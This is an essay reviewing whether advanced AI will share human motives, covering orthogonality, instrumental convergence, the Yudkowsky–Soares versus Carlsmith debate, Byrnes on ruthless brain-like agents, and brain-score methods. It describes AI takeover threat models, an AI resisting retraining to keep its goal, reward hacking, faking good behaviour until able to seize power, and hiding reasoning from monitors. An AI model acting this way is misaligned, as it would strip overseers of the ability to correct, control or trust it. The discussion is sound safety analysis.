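# Whether advanced AI will think and want as humans do, and how a human-like mind would behave without limits

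## The two questions and the terms they need

Forecasts of how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will behave often start from how people behave. People are the only highly intelligent agents with a long record, and that record includes much conquest and exploitation by people nobody could stop. Whether the record is relevant to AI depends on two questions. The first is how closely the workings and motives of advanced AI systems will resemble those of human minds. The second is what a human-like mind would do if nobody could stop it, and how much we can learn about that from human conflict and exploitation.

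The answer to the first question determines how much the second matters for AI. If AI systems have human-like motives, the conduct of conquerors, officials and prison guards is evidence about how those systems would behave. If they don't, that evidence is weaker, but the danger is not necessarily smaller. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. If its designers can reliably install a goal, we can expect the agent to pursue it. If they copied the agent from a human template, it may have inherited the template's motives. Even if nobody knows the goal, most capable agents have a reason to adopt certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, because these serve many different goals (he calls this instrumental convergence). Only the second method relies on evidence about people. A machine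 whose sole aim is to calculate digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, has no greed or fear of death, but it still has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Alien motives, meaning motives that people do not have and would find hard to predict, may be more dangerous than human-like ones because nobody has practice in dealing with them.

### Four levels of resemblance

"Human-like" is vague unless we specify in what respect. A system can resemble people in its *machinery* (what it consists of and how the parts connect), its *internal representations* (how it encodes and processes information), its *behaviour*, or its *motives* (what it acts to bring about, whether or not it feels anything).

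The first three levels loosely follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system by asking what problem it solves, by what procedure, and in what physical form. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which follows the rules of arithmetic whatever mechanism is inside it. Motives need a separate level because a system can solve a problem without wanting anything, as a cash register does.

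Arithmetic also supplies a clear case in which a model resembles people at one level but not at another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel inside the model. One estimated the rough size of the sum while the other worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the results to get 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Its answer and explanation were like a person's, but the procedure it had used was different. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without such help.

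Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. But other researchers have also found models doing arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a kind of helix, and add two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum. The two accounts differ in detail, and neither describes the way children learn to add at school.

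People who study language disagree about how far one can argue from one level to another. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report several colleagues' objection that a match with human behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the procedure or machinery behind it. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences are important, but reply that networks of different designs can converge on similar representations, that vision research has found striking parallels between artificial networks and the visual system, and that models are therefore a good source of hypotheses about brains. This seems a fair reply about how a system processes a sentence, but it helps much less with motives. A system trained on what frightened people write can produce the words of a frightened person, and the words alone do not settle whether anything in it works as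 fear does in people.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides training into two main stages.

In *pre-training*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people mostly wrote. Doing this well requires grammar and, as Ku and colleagues point out, inferences about the events that the words describe. When the text is about people, it presumably also requires inferring what a jealous or frightened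 person would say next. This is the main reason such systems resemble humans.

Predicting text is still not a normal human activity, and training on it can produce mistakes that people don't make. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in writing. A person who can count to 30 doesn't fail at 29 in this way. GPT-4 is an old model now, and these results don't show what current systems get wrong.

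*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into something useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use *reinforcement learning*, in which behaviour that earns a higher score (reward) becomes more likely. The score sometimes reflects human preferences between answers, but for mathematics and computer code it can come from an automatic check. Automatic checks matter for the first question because a program that passes its tests earns the reward whether or not a human would have written it that way, so this training need not keep a system close to its human source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. If this continues, human text may play a smaller and smaller part in shaping advanced systems, though nobody knows how much smaller.

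A further question is what post-training does to the human material already in the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, each with its own traits and aims, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story. This would explain some odd behavior, such as Claude once telling Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie" (Anthropic, *The persona selection model*).

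An *AI agent* is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, computer controls or a memory, with software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. Agents pursue goals over many steps with much less supervision than chatbots. They are therefore better for studying motives, because a system's motives show in what it keeps doing when circumstances change.

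### Three routes to advanced AI

In practice, developers are pursuing advanced AI by training language models further. These systems start out behaving much like humans, and their internal representations, formed on human writing, may or may not work as human ones do. Their machinery starts out with very little resemblance to ours. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with brains on this point, since engineers understand the hardware that runs a language model very well. Their motives are an open question, because a persona drawn from human writing might bring human motives with it, and later training might replace them.

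A second possibility is a reinforcement-learning agent that engineers build on brain-like principles. It learns from reward, perhaps with drives and memory systems modelled on an animal's, and need not start from human text. Such an agent would work like a brain, at least in outline, but would not necessarily have human motives, because its designers choose what it finds rewarding. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, writes in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that "the reward function of a designer brain could be tuned differently" from that of a person. His example is a willing slave that never eats or sleeps and wants only to work.

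The third route is *brain emulation*, software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Of the three routes, it would start out most like a human, including in its motives. But Bostrom warns that the copying process, or later operation and enhancement, could easily corrupt the person's goals and values. An emulation also might not have all the machinery of a human. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, divides Marr's physical level into a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the coupling of that organism with its surroundings. An emulation without a body would lack at least some of these, which could affect its motives, since hunger, fatigue and pain are among the things that move people.

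### The warning against anthropomorphism, and a proposal to ignore it

Writers on AI risk have long warned against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people measure by human differences; their brains would be hard to tell apart. He argues that an AI's motives could be less human than those of a creature from another planet, because the creature would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury or offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these. This argument draws on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

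The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on AI risk, gives a more recent version in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* and adds the opposite mistake, expecting an AI to act like a stereotypical machine. The first mistake is to suppose that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent unpaid work. The second is to suppose that they will carry on blindly with a task, never understanding that people wanted something else. In 1996, the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue after it gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it had no desire to win. Similarly, the site's writers foresee danger from an AI that competently pursues its own ends and is indifferent to the people in the way.

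Marks and colleagues use their persona model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, and recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants. They disagree with Bostrom less than it seems, because his argument concerns what is possible across all minds that anyone might build, and a language model is not a random sample of those minds, since its developers trained it on human writing. But their advice is only reliable to the extent that the persona controls what the system does, and nothing guarantees that it will still do so after much more reinforcement learning.

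Shanahan (2015) responded to the warning by proposing that engineers make AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain. In *Minds Like Ours*, a Cambridge lecture of February 2015, he granted that an AI built from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control. IBTimes UK reported that, given a choice between a ruthless optimiser with no moral reasoning and a human-like mind, he said "Right now my vote is for option two", in the hope of a harmonious coexistence. He wanted such a machine to recognise others, form relationships and feel empathy. However, he expected commercial and military competition to favour the optimisers, and he was uneasy about his own option because a machine capable of empathy might also be capable of suffering.

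The proposal depends on two uncertain inferences. The first is that an AI with human machinery will have human motives, but Shanahan's own example of the willing slave shows how a designer could build the machinery without the motives. The second is that an AI with human motives will treat everyone else well. Among people, empathy operates alongside police, rivals, reputations and the need for other people's help. The second question is what empathy would do without these other influences.

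### What "unbounded" means

An agent is *unbounded* if it is so capable, relative to everyone else, that no one can punish, stop or correct it. *Superior capability* depends on who else is around. A modern army would have it among Bronze Age villages but not among other modern armies. *No accountability* often comes with superior capability, but an agent can have either without the other. A hereditary king of ordinary ability may answer to nobody, while a brilliant AI is still accountable if its developers can retrain it or switch it off.

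The remaining part is the *ability to copy or change oneself*, which has almost no human precedent. Bostrom notes that software agents could copy themselves exactly, swap memories, download skills and radically alter their own personalities. A dictator needs soldiers and clerks, who may refuse him, but an agent that can copy itself could staff its own army. A dictator also gets old, and he cannot simply decide to stop feeling pity, while an agent that can edit itself could remove the pity. It could also make itself kinder, and Bostrom allows for an agent whose goal is to become more compassionate. No human being has been unbounded in this full sense. Even the most powerful rulers had at best a large advantage in capability and very little accountability, for a limited time, and with the mind they were born with.

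The available kinds of evidence therefore bear on the two questions unequally:

| Kind of evidence | Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of intelligence and goals | Mainly the first | Whether human motives come with intelligence |
| Brain recordings compared with models | First | Machinery and representations |
| Studies of model internals | First | Representations, and possibly motives |
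| Experiments on how AI systems and people think | First | Behaviour |
| Experiments on AI systems under threat and in conflict | Both | Behaviour, and motives by inference |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Both | Behaviour outside the laboratory |
| Studies of people who hold power | Second | Human conduct with weak accountability |
| History of conquest, exploitation and restraint | Second | Human conduct with superior capability |
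| Thought experiments | Second | Copying and self-change, which no human case includes |

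## Theory: whether intelligence brings human motives with it

Most theorists of AI risk reject the idea that human motives, such as the desire for status, companionship or revenge, come with intelligence. In their view, a machine could be able to run a business without wanting any of these things. They disagree about what would replace human motives, and about whether such a machine would be more or less dangerous than a person.

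### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner starts from a goal and some beliefs about the world, and works out which actions would achieve the goal. Skill at this does not determine what the goal is. Accurate beliefs do not determine it either, at least if David Hume was right that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. So the same ability could in principle be used to cure malaria or to count blades of grass.

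Some philosophers think that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without caring about it, so one might object that a very intelligent being would work out what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the richer kind of rationality that includes moral understanding, and that its planning ability would be enough to make it dangerous. The reply seems sound, but it depends on setting aside much of what people ordinarily mean by wisdom.

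A promising young chess player who lost all passion for the game, and all desire to be the best at it, would soon stop winning. The chess computer Deep Blue never had either, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this was no handicap. People may need such motives to do a task well even though the task itself doesn't require them. But chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, so Deep Blue's success doesn't show whether a machine could found companies or invent new sciences without something like curiosity.

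The thesis is equally consistent with a superintelligence that loves its neighbours and one that counts blades of grass. We therefore need another argument to tell which kinds developers are likely to produce, or how either would behave.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an argument about behaviour in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

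1. An agent has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. The agent plans well enough to see what would make success more likely.
3. For most goals of this kind, success is more likely if the agent survives, keeps its present goal, improves its abilities and gains resources.
4. So most such agents have a reason to seek these things, whatever their final goals are.

An agent can have a reason to keep its present goal even if it does not value staying the same for its own sake. Suppose an AI wants to cure cancer, and its developers plan to retrain it to write advertising. The AI has a reason to prevent this, because it would no longer work on cancer afterwards, which would be a disaster for its present goal. People, by contrast, often expect their values to change as they get older, and many are glad when this happens.

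The conclusion is only that the agent has a reason to seize power, and other considerations may outweigh that reason. An agent with an hour-long task has little use for a fortune that takes ten years to build. An agent that also cares how it gets its results may refuse some very effective methods. Much of the later dispute is about how likely an agent with a reason to seize power is to actually try.

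### Whether machines would want to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social primates, among whom high rank brought food and mates. Machines have no such history, so on this view an AI would want to dominate people only if somebody built the desire into it.

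Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is off. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

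The two sides are partly talking about different things. Zador and LeCun seem right that an AI need not enjoy power or resent rivals, which would affect how it behaves. A human ruler may go on humiliating a defeated enemy for pleasure, but the coffee robot would have no reason to keep acting against an enemy once its way to the kitchen was clear. Still, an AI without a drive to dominate might do some of the things that dominant people do. LeCun's answer is therefore more important than the point about evolution. If he is right, safety depends on how long-term an AI's goals are and what else it cares about, and designers have some control over both.

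Other critics doubt that the list of convergent aims follows from rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined drawing an agent's desires at random and used decision theory to work out which choices would become more likely. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

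A simple example shows why agents tend to prefer more choices. Suppose the left door leads to one outcome and the right door leads to a free choice among three. If we rank the four outcomes at random, the best one is behind the right door three times out of four, so even an agent that doesn't value freedom for its own sake will usually go right. The natural reply to Gallow is that money and computing power usually widen an agent's choices too. But an agent with random desires would still go left a quarter of the time, and developers don't pick an AI's desires at random. We can't tell from rationality alone whether their training methods make dangerous desires more or less common than they would be by chance.

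### From alien drives to catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the facts about training make matters worse. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), reconstructs their central argument in four steps, which come to this:

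1. Present methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world, and would then pursue what it likes best as hard as it can.
4. So if people build superintelligence by present methods, they will get an almost worthless world.

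Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about strange drives with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. They wanted sex and calories, which used to lead to descendants. When technology gave them more options, they invented condoms and ice cream. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for helpfulness may get an AI that wants things that merely coincided with helpfulness in training. Nobody would notice the difference until the AI had new options.

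They also argue that the drives are likely to be ambitious. If an AI has a huge mix of preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy, so the mix as a whole can never be fully satisfied. Even if that preference is for something trivial and the AI has enough of everything else, it might still have a use for the rest of the planet.

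None of this requires an AI to hate or misunderstand people. On the companion site, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they reject anthropomorphic and mechanomorphic arguments even when these favour their own conclusion. They complain that *The Matrix* makes both mistakes by showing machines that are cold because they are machines, yet feel a very human disgust at people's illogic and emotion.

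One can accept this advice about reasoning and still doubt the argument, because an AI could lack a human sense of fairness without having drives that are fatal to us. To show that it will have such drives, we need evidence about what training produces, and here language models differ from evolved animals in at least one important way.

### Human concepts from human text

Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on), because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith points out that a language model, by contrast, has to learn during pre-training what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm, before developers begin to shape its conduct. The model might understand honesty perfectly and still be indifferent to it, but already having the concept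 makes it more likely that training will turn honesty into a motive.

Carlsmith offers some evidence that this has happened. Researchers who look inside models often find understandable representations, although he admits that these are also the ones they are most likely to notice. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave decently in many situations it did not cover. As of November 2025, models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for reasons people can follow. They were trying to finish a task or be helpful, or they had slipped into another persona. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue in pursuit of a very strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast.

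He also accuses pessimists of learning only from bad news. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile and erratic conversations. Many people took this as a sign that alignment is hard, but few of them became more optimistic when most later chatbots behaved well. One commenter on the essay replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic and had never expected weak systems to behave badly, so neither Sydney nor the later chatbots changed their views much. That position is consistent, but it also means that Sydney's behavior is little evidence of how strong systems will behave.

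Carlsmith uses "human-like" here to mean only that a motive is structured by human concepts. A machine that cared only about paperclips, in the ordinary sense of the word, would therefore have a human-like motive, although no person has ever wanted such a thing. His evidence concerns two of the four levels of resemblance, internal representations and behaviour. It makes motives that we have no concepts for less likely, but it does little to rule out motives that no person has had.

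In any case, Carlsmith does not rely much on this. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them. In a talk the next month, he showed a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which repeatedly used the phrase "they parted illusions" and mentioned possible "watchers". It is unclear what such text means, but he allowed that it wasn't crazy to read it as the work of an alien mind that might betray you.

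### Safety without human-like motives

Carlsmith's main reply is that even if advanced AIs do have alien motives, catastrophe still doesn't follow, because the argument assumes that an AI's values must be exactly right. He is willing to grant this for what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign* AI, one that people would trust to shape the entire future with no further correction. An agent that pushes slightly wrong values to the limit may well produce something worthless. This problem, called value fragility, also raises the question of whether people would be safe from one another. But Carlsmith does not think anyone should be trying to build a sovereign. He notes that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, although it would then use its power for good.

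Carlsmith would rather developers built AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, which is close to what other writers mean by corrigible. Such an AI needs a motive that applies to its actions rather than to the state of the distant future. For example, someone who refuses to lie won't tell a lie now, even if being honest will lead them to tell five lies next week. They aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies, whether their own or everyone's. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat seizing power the same way, refusing whenever the option comes up.

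The refusal may not have to rest on a human concept. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty in every case the AI met during training but differs from it in some others. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it actually meets and it then does something catastrophic. Neither is guaranteed. Two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still be honest with each other every day.

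An image classifier can be reliable without recognising things as humans do. People can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, while any human still sees a gorilla. Yet the same classifier may label ordinary new photographs well enough to be useful. Carlsmith compares two tasks for such a system: picking out the cats in a set of unfamiliar pictures, and producing the most cat-like image possible. A small flaw in its concept of a cat does more harm in the second task, because a search for the maximum tends to find the places where the flaw matters. He suggests that refusing rogue actions is more like the first task. He says he has seen underdeveloped arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction does.

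Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the claim that at least one of an AI's drives will be open-ended. What an AI does depends on how much it wants power, how content it is with its honest options, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failing. A little ambition is enough for a takeover only if the AI has almost no reason against it. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this will be the case, and that their assumption is wrong for AIs of intermediate ability, which can still fail and which people can still restrict.

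This reply is good for intermediate systems but much weaker for an unbounded agent, which by definition has no punishment to fear. Such an agent would refrain from a takeover only if it were content with what it has or unwilling to do what a takeover involves, and nobody could correct these motives if they turned out to be wrong.

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue goals that take years, such as making money, and that those AIs will have some reason to gain power. He also grants that an AI forbidden to lie may look for a way to take over without lying. Writers on alignment call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, and it would arise even for an AI with impeccable human scruples if enough routes to power were open. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a prohibition. An AI will override one with too little weight when the stakes are high,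 but if the weight is infinite, the AI may become so obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of a lie that it does nothing useful.

He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives. Such motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do when it first gets a real chance to seize power, and they could lead it to fake good behaviour until that chance comes. He hopes people can use earlier, weaker systems to find a better way of building the later ones before they have to rely on them.

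Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this by raising an AI's abilities only where it has no way to go rogue, and testing it at its new level before releasing it. After release, they could check a random sample of its work, so that it could never tell a supervised task from an unsupervised one. This seems possible in principle, but it would require unusually careful developers, and he doesn't show that there will be any.

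### Byrnes on brain-like agents

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that an AI would hold to its prohibitions as firmly as people do. People who keep their word even when doing so is against their interests usually care about being the sort of person who keeps it. An AI trained to achieve results might learn the same rule only as an external limit on how it pursues its real aims. If so, we need to know where human scruples come from and whether a machine would have them for the same reasons.

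Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an account of the brain by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. He divides the brain into two interacting systems. A *learning subsystem* starts out knowing little and picks up skills and knowledge over a lifetime. A *steering subsystem*, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and rewards that shape what the first one learns. The steering subsystem makes pain bad and makes food good when one is hungry, but the learning subsystem could have served quite different goals.

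This is orthogonality applied to the brain, and it leads Byrnes to a gloomy conclusion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he starts from the fact that an AI could not found companies or invent new sciences by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people do, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

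A brain-like agent would learn a model of the world, use it to predict the results of its possible actions, and choose the actions that promise the most reward. Such methods are designed to maximise a score by any available means, and Byrnes says that researchers who used them before language models became dominant know how ruthless they are. A reward that sounds harmless can lead to sinister behaviour. If the agent gets reward when a human is happy, drugging the human is a good way to get it. If it loses reward when people catch it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

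Human brains also learn from reward, but Byrnes argues that most people aren't like this because their reward function includes social drives. He thinks the most important of these is one he calls *Approval Reward*. A person feels good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The same signal comes to fire even when they are alone, because they imagine what a friend or hero would think. Someone saving up for a car, for example, may enjoy saving from the first week because they already feel proud of their self-control. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is the main reason people feel pride, follow norms in private and want to be better people, and that it also leads them to seek status and avoid blame.

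A programmer could not recreate Approval Reward by secretly rewarding a robot each time it follows a rule. The robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, so it could still break them when nobody is looking. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts as well as their actions. A man who plans to betray a friend may feel ashamed before he acts, and he cannot hide the plan from his own reward system.

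Some of Byrnes's readers doubted that people care about each other very much without outside incentives. He replied with a hypothetical case in which an elderly woman is alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, go and do the dishes, or comfort her, and nobody would ever know which. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter. One reader agreed, but remarked that parental instincts are especially strong and that many people choose not to look after their own parents. Neither had data. The case makes it plausible that people have some concern for others that does not depend on incentives, but it is little evidence of how far that concern extends to strangers or to people who are in their way.

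If Byrnes is right about where decency comes from, an AI could have a learning system like the human cortex and plan as people do, yet still be ruthless because its designers had left out the part of the steering system that makes people care. Shanahan made a similar point about designers' choices with his willing slave, but Byrnes adds that designers will get a ruthless AI unless they act to prevent it. He says nobody currently knows how to write the missing part. He thinks a solution probably exists, since humans exist, but allows that it might require growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed. He is also unsure whether wanting people's approval would keep an agent decent once it had vastly more power than all of them.

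*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful account of where concern for others comes from. It starts from the idea that people get along by constantly simulating what others want and expect. These simulations may bring a weak drive to give others what they want, which would explain why pleasing a stranger often feels good. If so, an AI that became better at simulating people would also tend to become kinder. But some people seem to have the skill without the kindness. A successful con artist, for example, has to predict very accurately what his victims want, and he uses that knowledge to rob them.

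### Why Byrnes discounts today's language models

Byrnes agrees that language models are mostly not ruthless. He thinks they are weak evidence about superintelligence because they get almost all their abilities by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either. He expects that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that developers will want to go further because an AI that could would be enormously valuable. They will then either modify language models to rely much more on the search for results, or replace them with something that does. Byrnes expects them to be replaced, but thinks ruthlessness follows in both cases.

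Byrnes illustrates the limit by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. The test is whether they would produce new sciences and industries. Humans did something like this between 30,000 BC and today with no outside teacher, but Byrnes thinks present language models could not. They would have to keep updating their weights with what they discovered, and something would have to sort the good ideas from the bad, or errors would pile up. He argues that this sorting would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human text would make up less and less of them, and the decency they had picked up from it would fade too.

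One reader challenged the claim about imitation, pointing out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of how developers train language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training. If much of a model's ability already comes from pursuing rewards, and the model still behaves fairly decently, that should count against Byrnes. He answers that spending more computation on reinforcement learning does not make pre-training irrelevant, and he cites several papers that play down what reinforcement learning adds. He may be right, but then his theory makes no sharp prediction about systems that depend heavily on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which are the ones developers are now building.

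The best reply in the discussion appeals to human evolution rather than to language models. A commenter argued that pretending to care about one's friends while exploiting them is risky, because people are good at reading each other and the liar has to maintain two stories. Our ancestors were under pressure to seem like good allies, and as a result most of them really were. Developers could put AIs under similar pressure by having equally capable AIs judge whether their conduct is deceptive. Unlike our ancestors, developers can also look inside an AI, watch everything it does and run it through the same situation many times. If this works, nobody needs to find out how Approval Reward operates in the brain.

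Byrnes replies that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works. It will be honest for as long as honesty benefits it, so selection wouldn't favor a sincerely honest agent over it. He says people find lying tiring because most of them aren't sociopaths, and that a superintelligence could easily work out what its judges wanted. He grants that tools for reading an AI's thoughts might change this. However, he expects them to reveal scheming, and developers who then trained against what they saw might only teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

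The commenter's case seems stronger while the judges keep pace with the AI, and he accepts that we are in trouble if its abilities rise while the checks stay the same. An AI in that position is close to the definition of an unbounded agent. Selection might still help by producing an AI that is sincerely decent before it outgrows its judges. Another commenter, who hoped for something similar, proposed that developers keep training an AI's character as long as it keeps learning, and that the AI check its own changes against its existing values. He thought it more than 50% likely that good character would survive, but was a little more nervous about superintelligence.

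### What each side predicts

Zador and LeCun's view implies that an AI will not try to preserve itself unless someone has given it a drive to do so. Russell expects any capable agent to resist if it has a goal to finish and can see that someone is about to stop it. Shutdown experiments are relevant to this disagreement, but they are hard to interpret for language models, which could have learned self-preservation from human stories.

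Yudkowsky and Soares expect the good behavior of current AIs to break down as AIs become more capable, with fatal results. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs able to do a great deal of safety research will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did. When alien motives do affect an AI's behavior, he thinks they may often make it act strangely without seeking power. He also expects determined testing to expose such motives, unless the AI is deliberately hiding them. Repeated failures in which increasingly capable AIs sought power for bizarre ends of their own would be strong evidence against his view.

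Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, used only reinforcement learning, and got a capable language model that was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved decently after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. He did not say that either result would change his mind. People who trust selection or continued character training should expect a decent system at least in the second case, provided that its judges can still tell what it is doing.

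## Brain recordings compared with language models

Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much a trained network has in common with people. For language and vision, researchers can partly test this by comparing a model's internal activity with recordings of people's brains. They usually use the *brain score*, which measures how well the model's activity predicts brain activity in data that was not used to fit the prediction. Some researchers take high brain scores as a sign that AI systems and brains are converging on the same way of processing information, and so on similar internal representations, despite their very different machinery.

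### How researchers compute a brain score

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Most of them (22) used the same basic method. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, applied it to recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. It works like this:

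1. A person listens to the story in a scanner, which measures activity across the brain every two seconds.
2. The model reads the same words. For each word, the researchers copy out the activity of one of the model's layers, which in their main model is a list of 768 numbers.
3. They delay these numbers and spread them out in time, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond to a word.
4. For each brain region, they fit a linear map, which multiplies each of the model's numbers by a coefficient and adds up the results. They choose the coefficients that best reproduce the region's activity in eight of the story's nine parts.
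5. They use the map to predict the region's activity in the ninth part, and correlate the prediction with the recording. They repeat this until they have held back every part once, and then average the nine correlations.

Let *x* be the model's list of numbers at a given moment and *y* the region's activity. Fitting finds the coefficients *w* that minimise the sum of (*y* − *w·x*)² over the eight parts, plus a penalty *λ*|*w*|² that discourages large coefficients. The brain score is the correlation between *w·x* and *y* in the part held back, because a map with hundreds of coefficients can always reproduce some of the noise in the data used to fit it.

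The details vary between studies. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, used seven listeners, fitted the map on nine autobiographical stories and tested it on another. It also left out the parts of the brain where the recordings were too noisy.

### What a high score means

A high score means that the model's activity carries information about what the brain region is doing, but the two may still be doing different things. Suppose someone uses the transcript of a football commentary to predict how loud the crowd was. The predictions might be quite good because the commentator and the crowd both respond to the match, even though the commentator is describing it and the crowd is cheering. Similarly, a model and a listener both respond to the words of a story. A linear map can use anything they have in common as a result, including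 information about how often certain words occur.

The size of a score is also hard to interpret. A person who hears the same story twice produces two different recordings, so no model can reach a correlation of 1. Some researchers therefore divide the correlation by a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could get. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used recordings of six people reading 243 sentences, kept only the most reliable tenth of the measurement points, and divided by a ceiling of 0.32. The best of 19 models scored 0.65, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.2. Yang and colleagues averaged over whole regions without dividing by a ceiling, and their average for the best-predicted brain network was 0.038. We can't compare the two results directly, but in both studies the models left most of the recorded activity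 unexplained.

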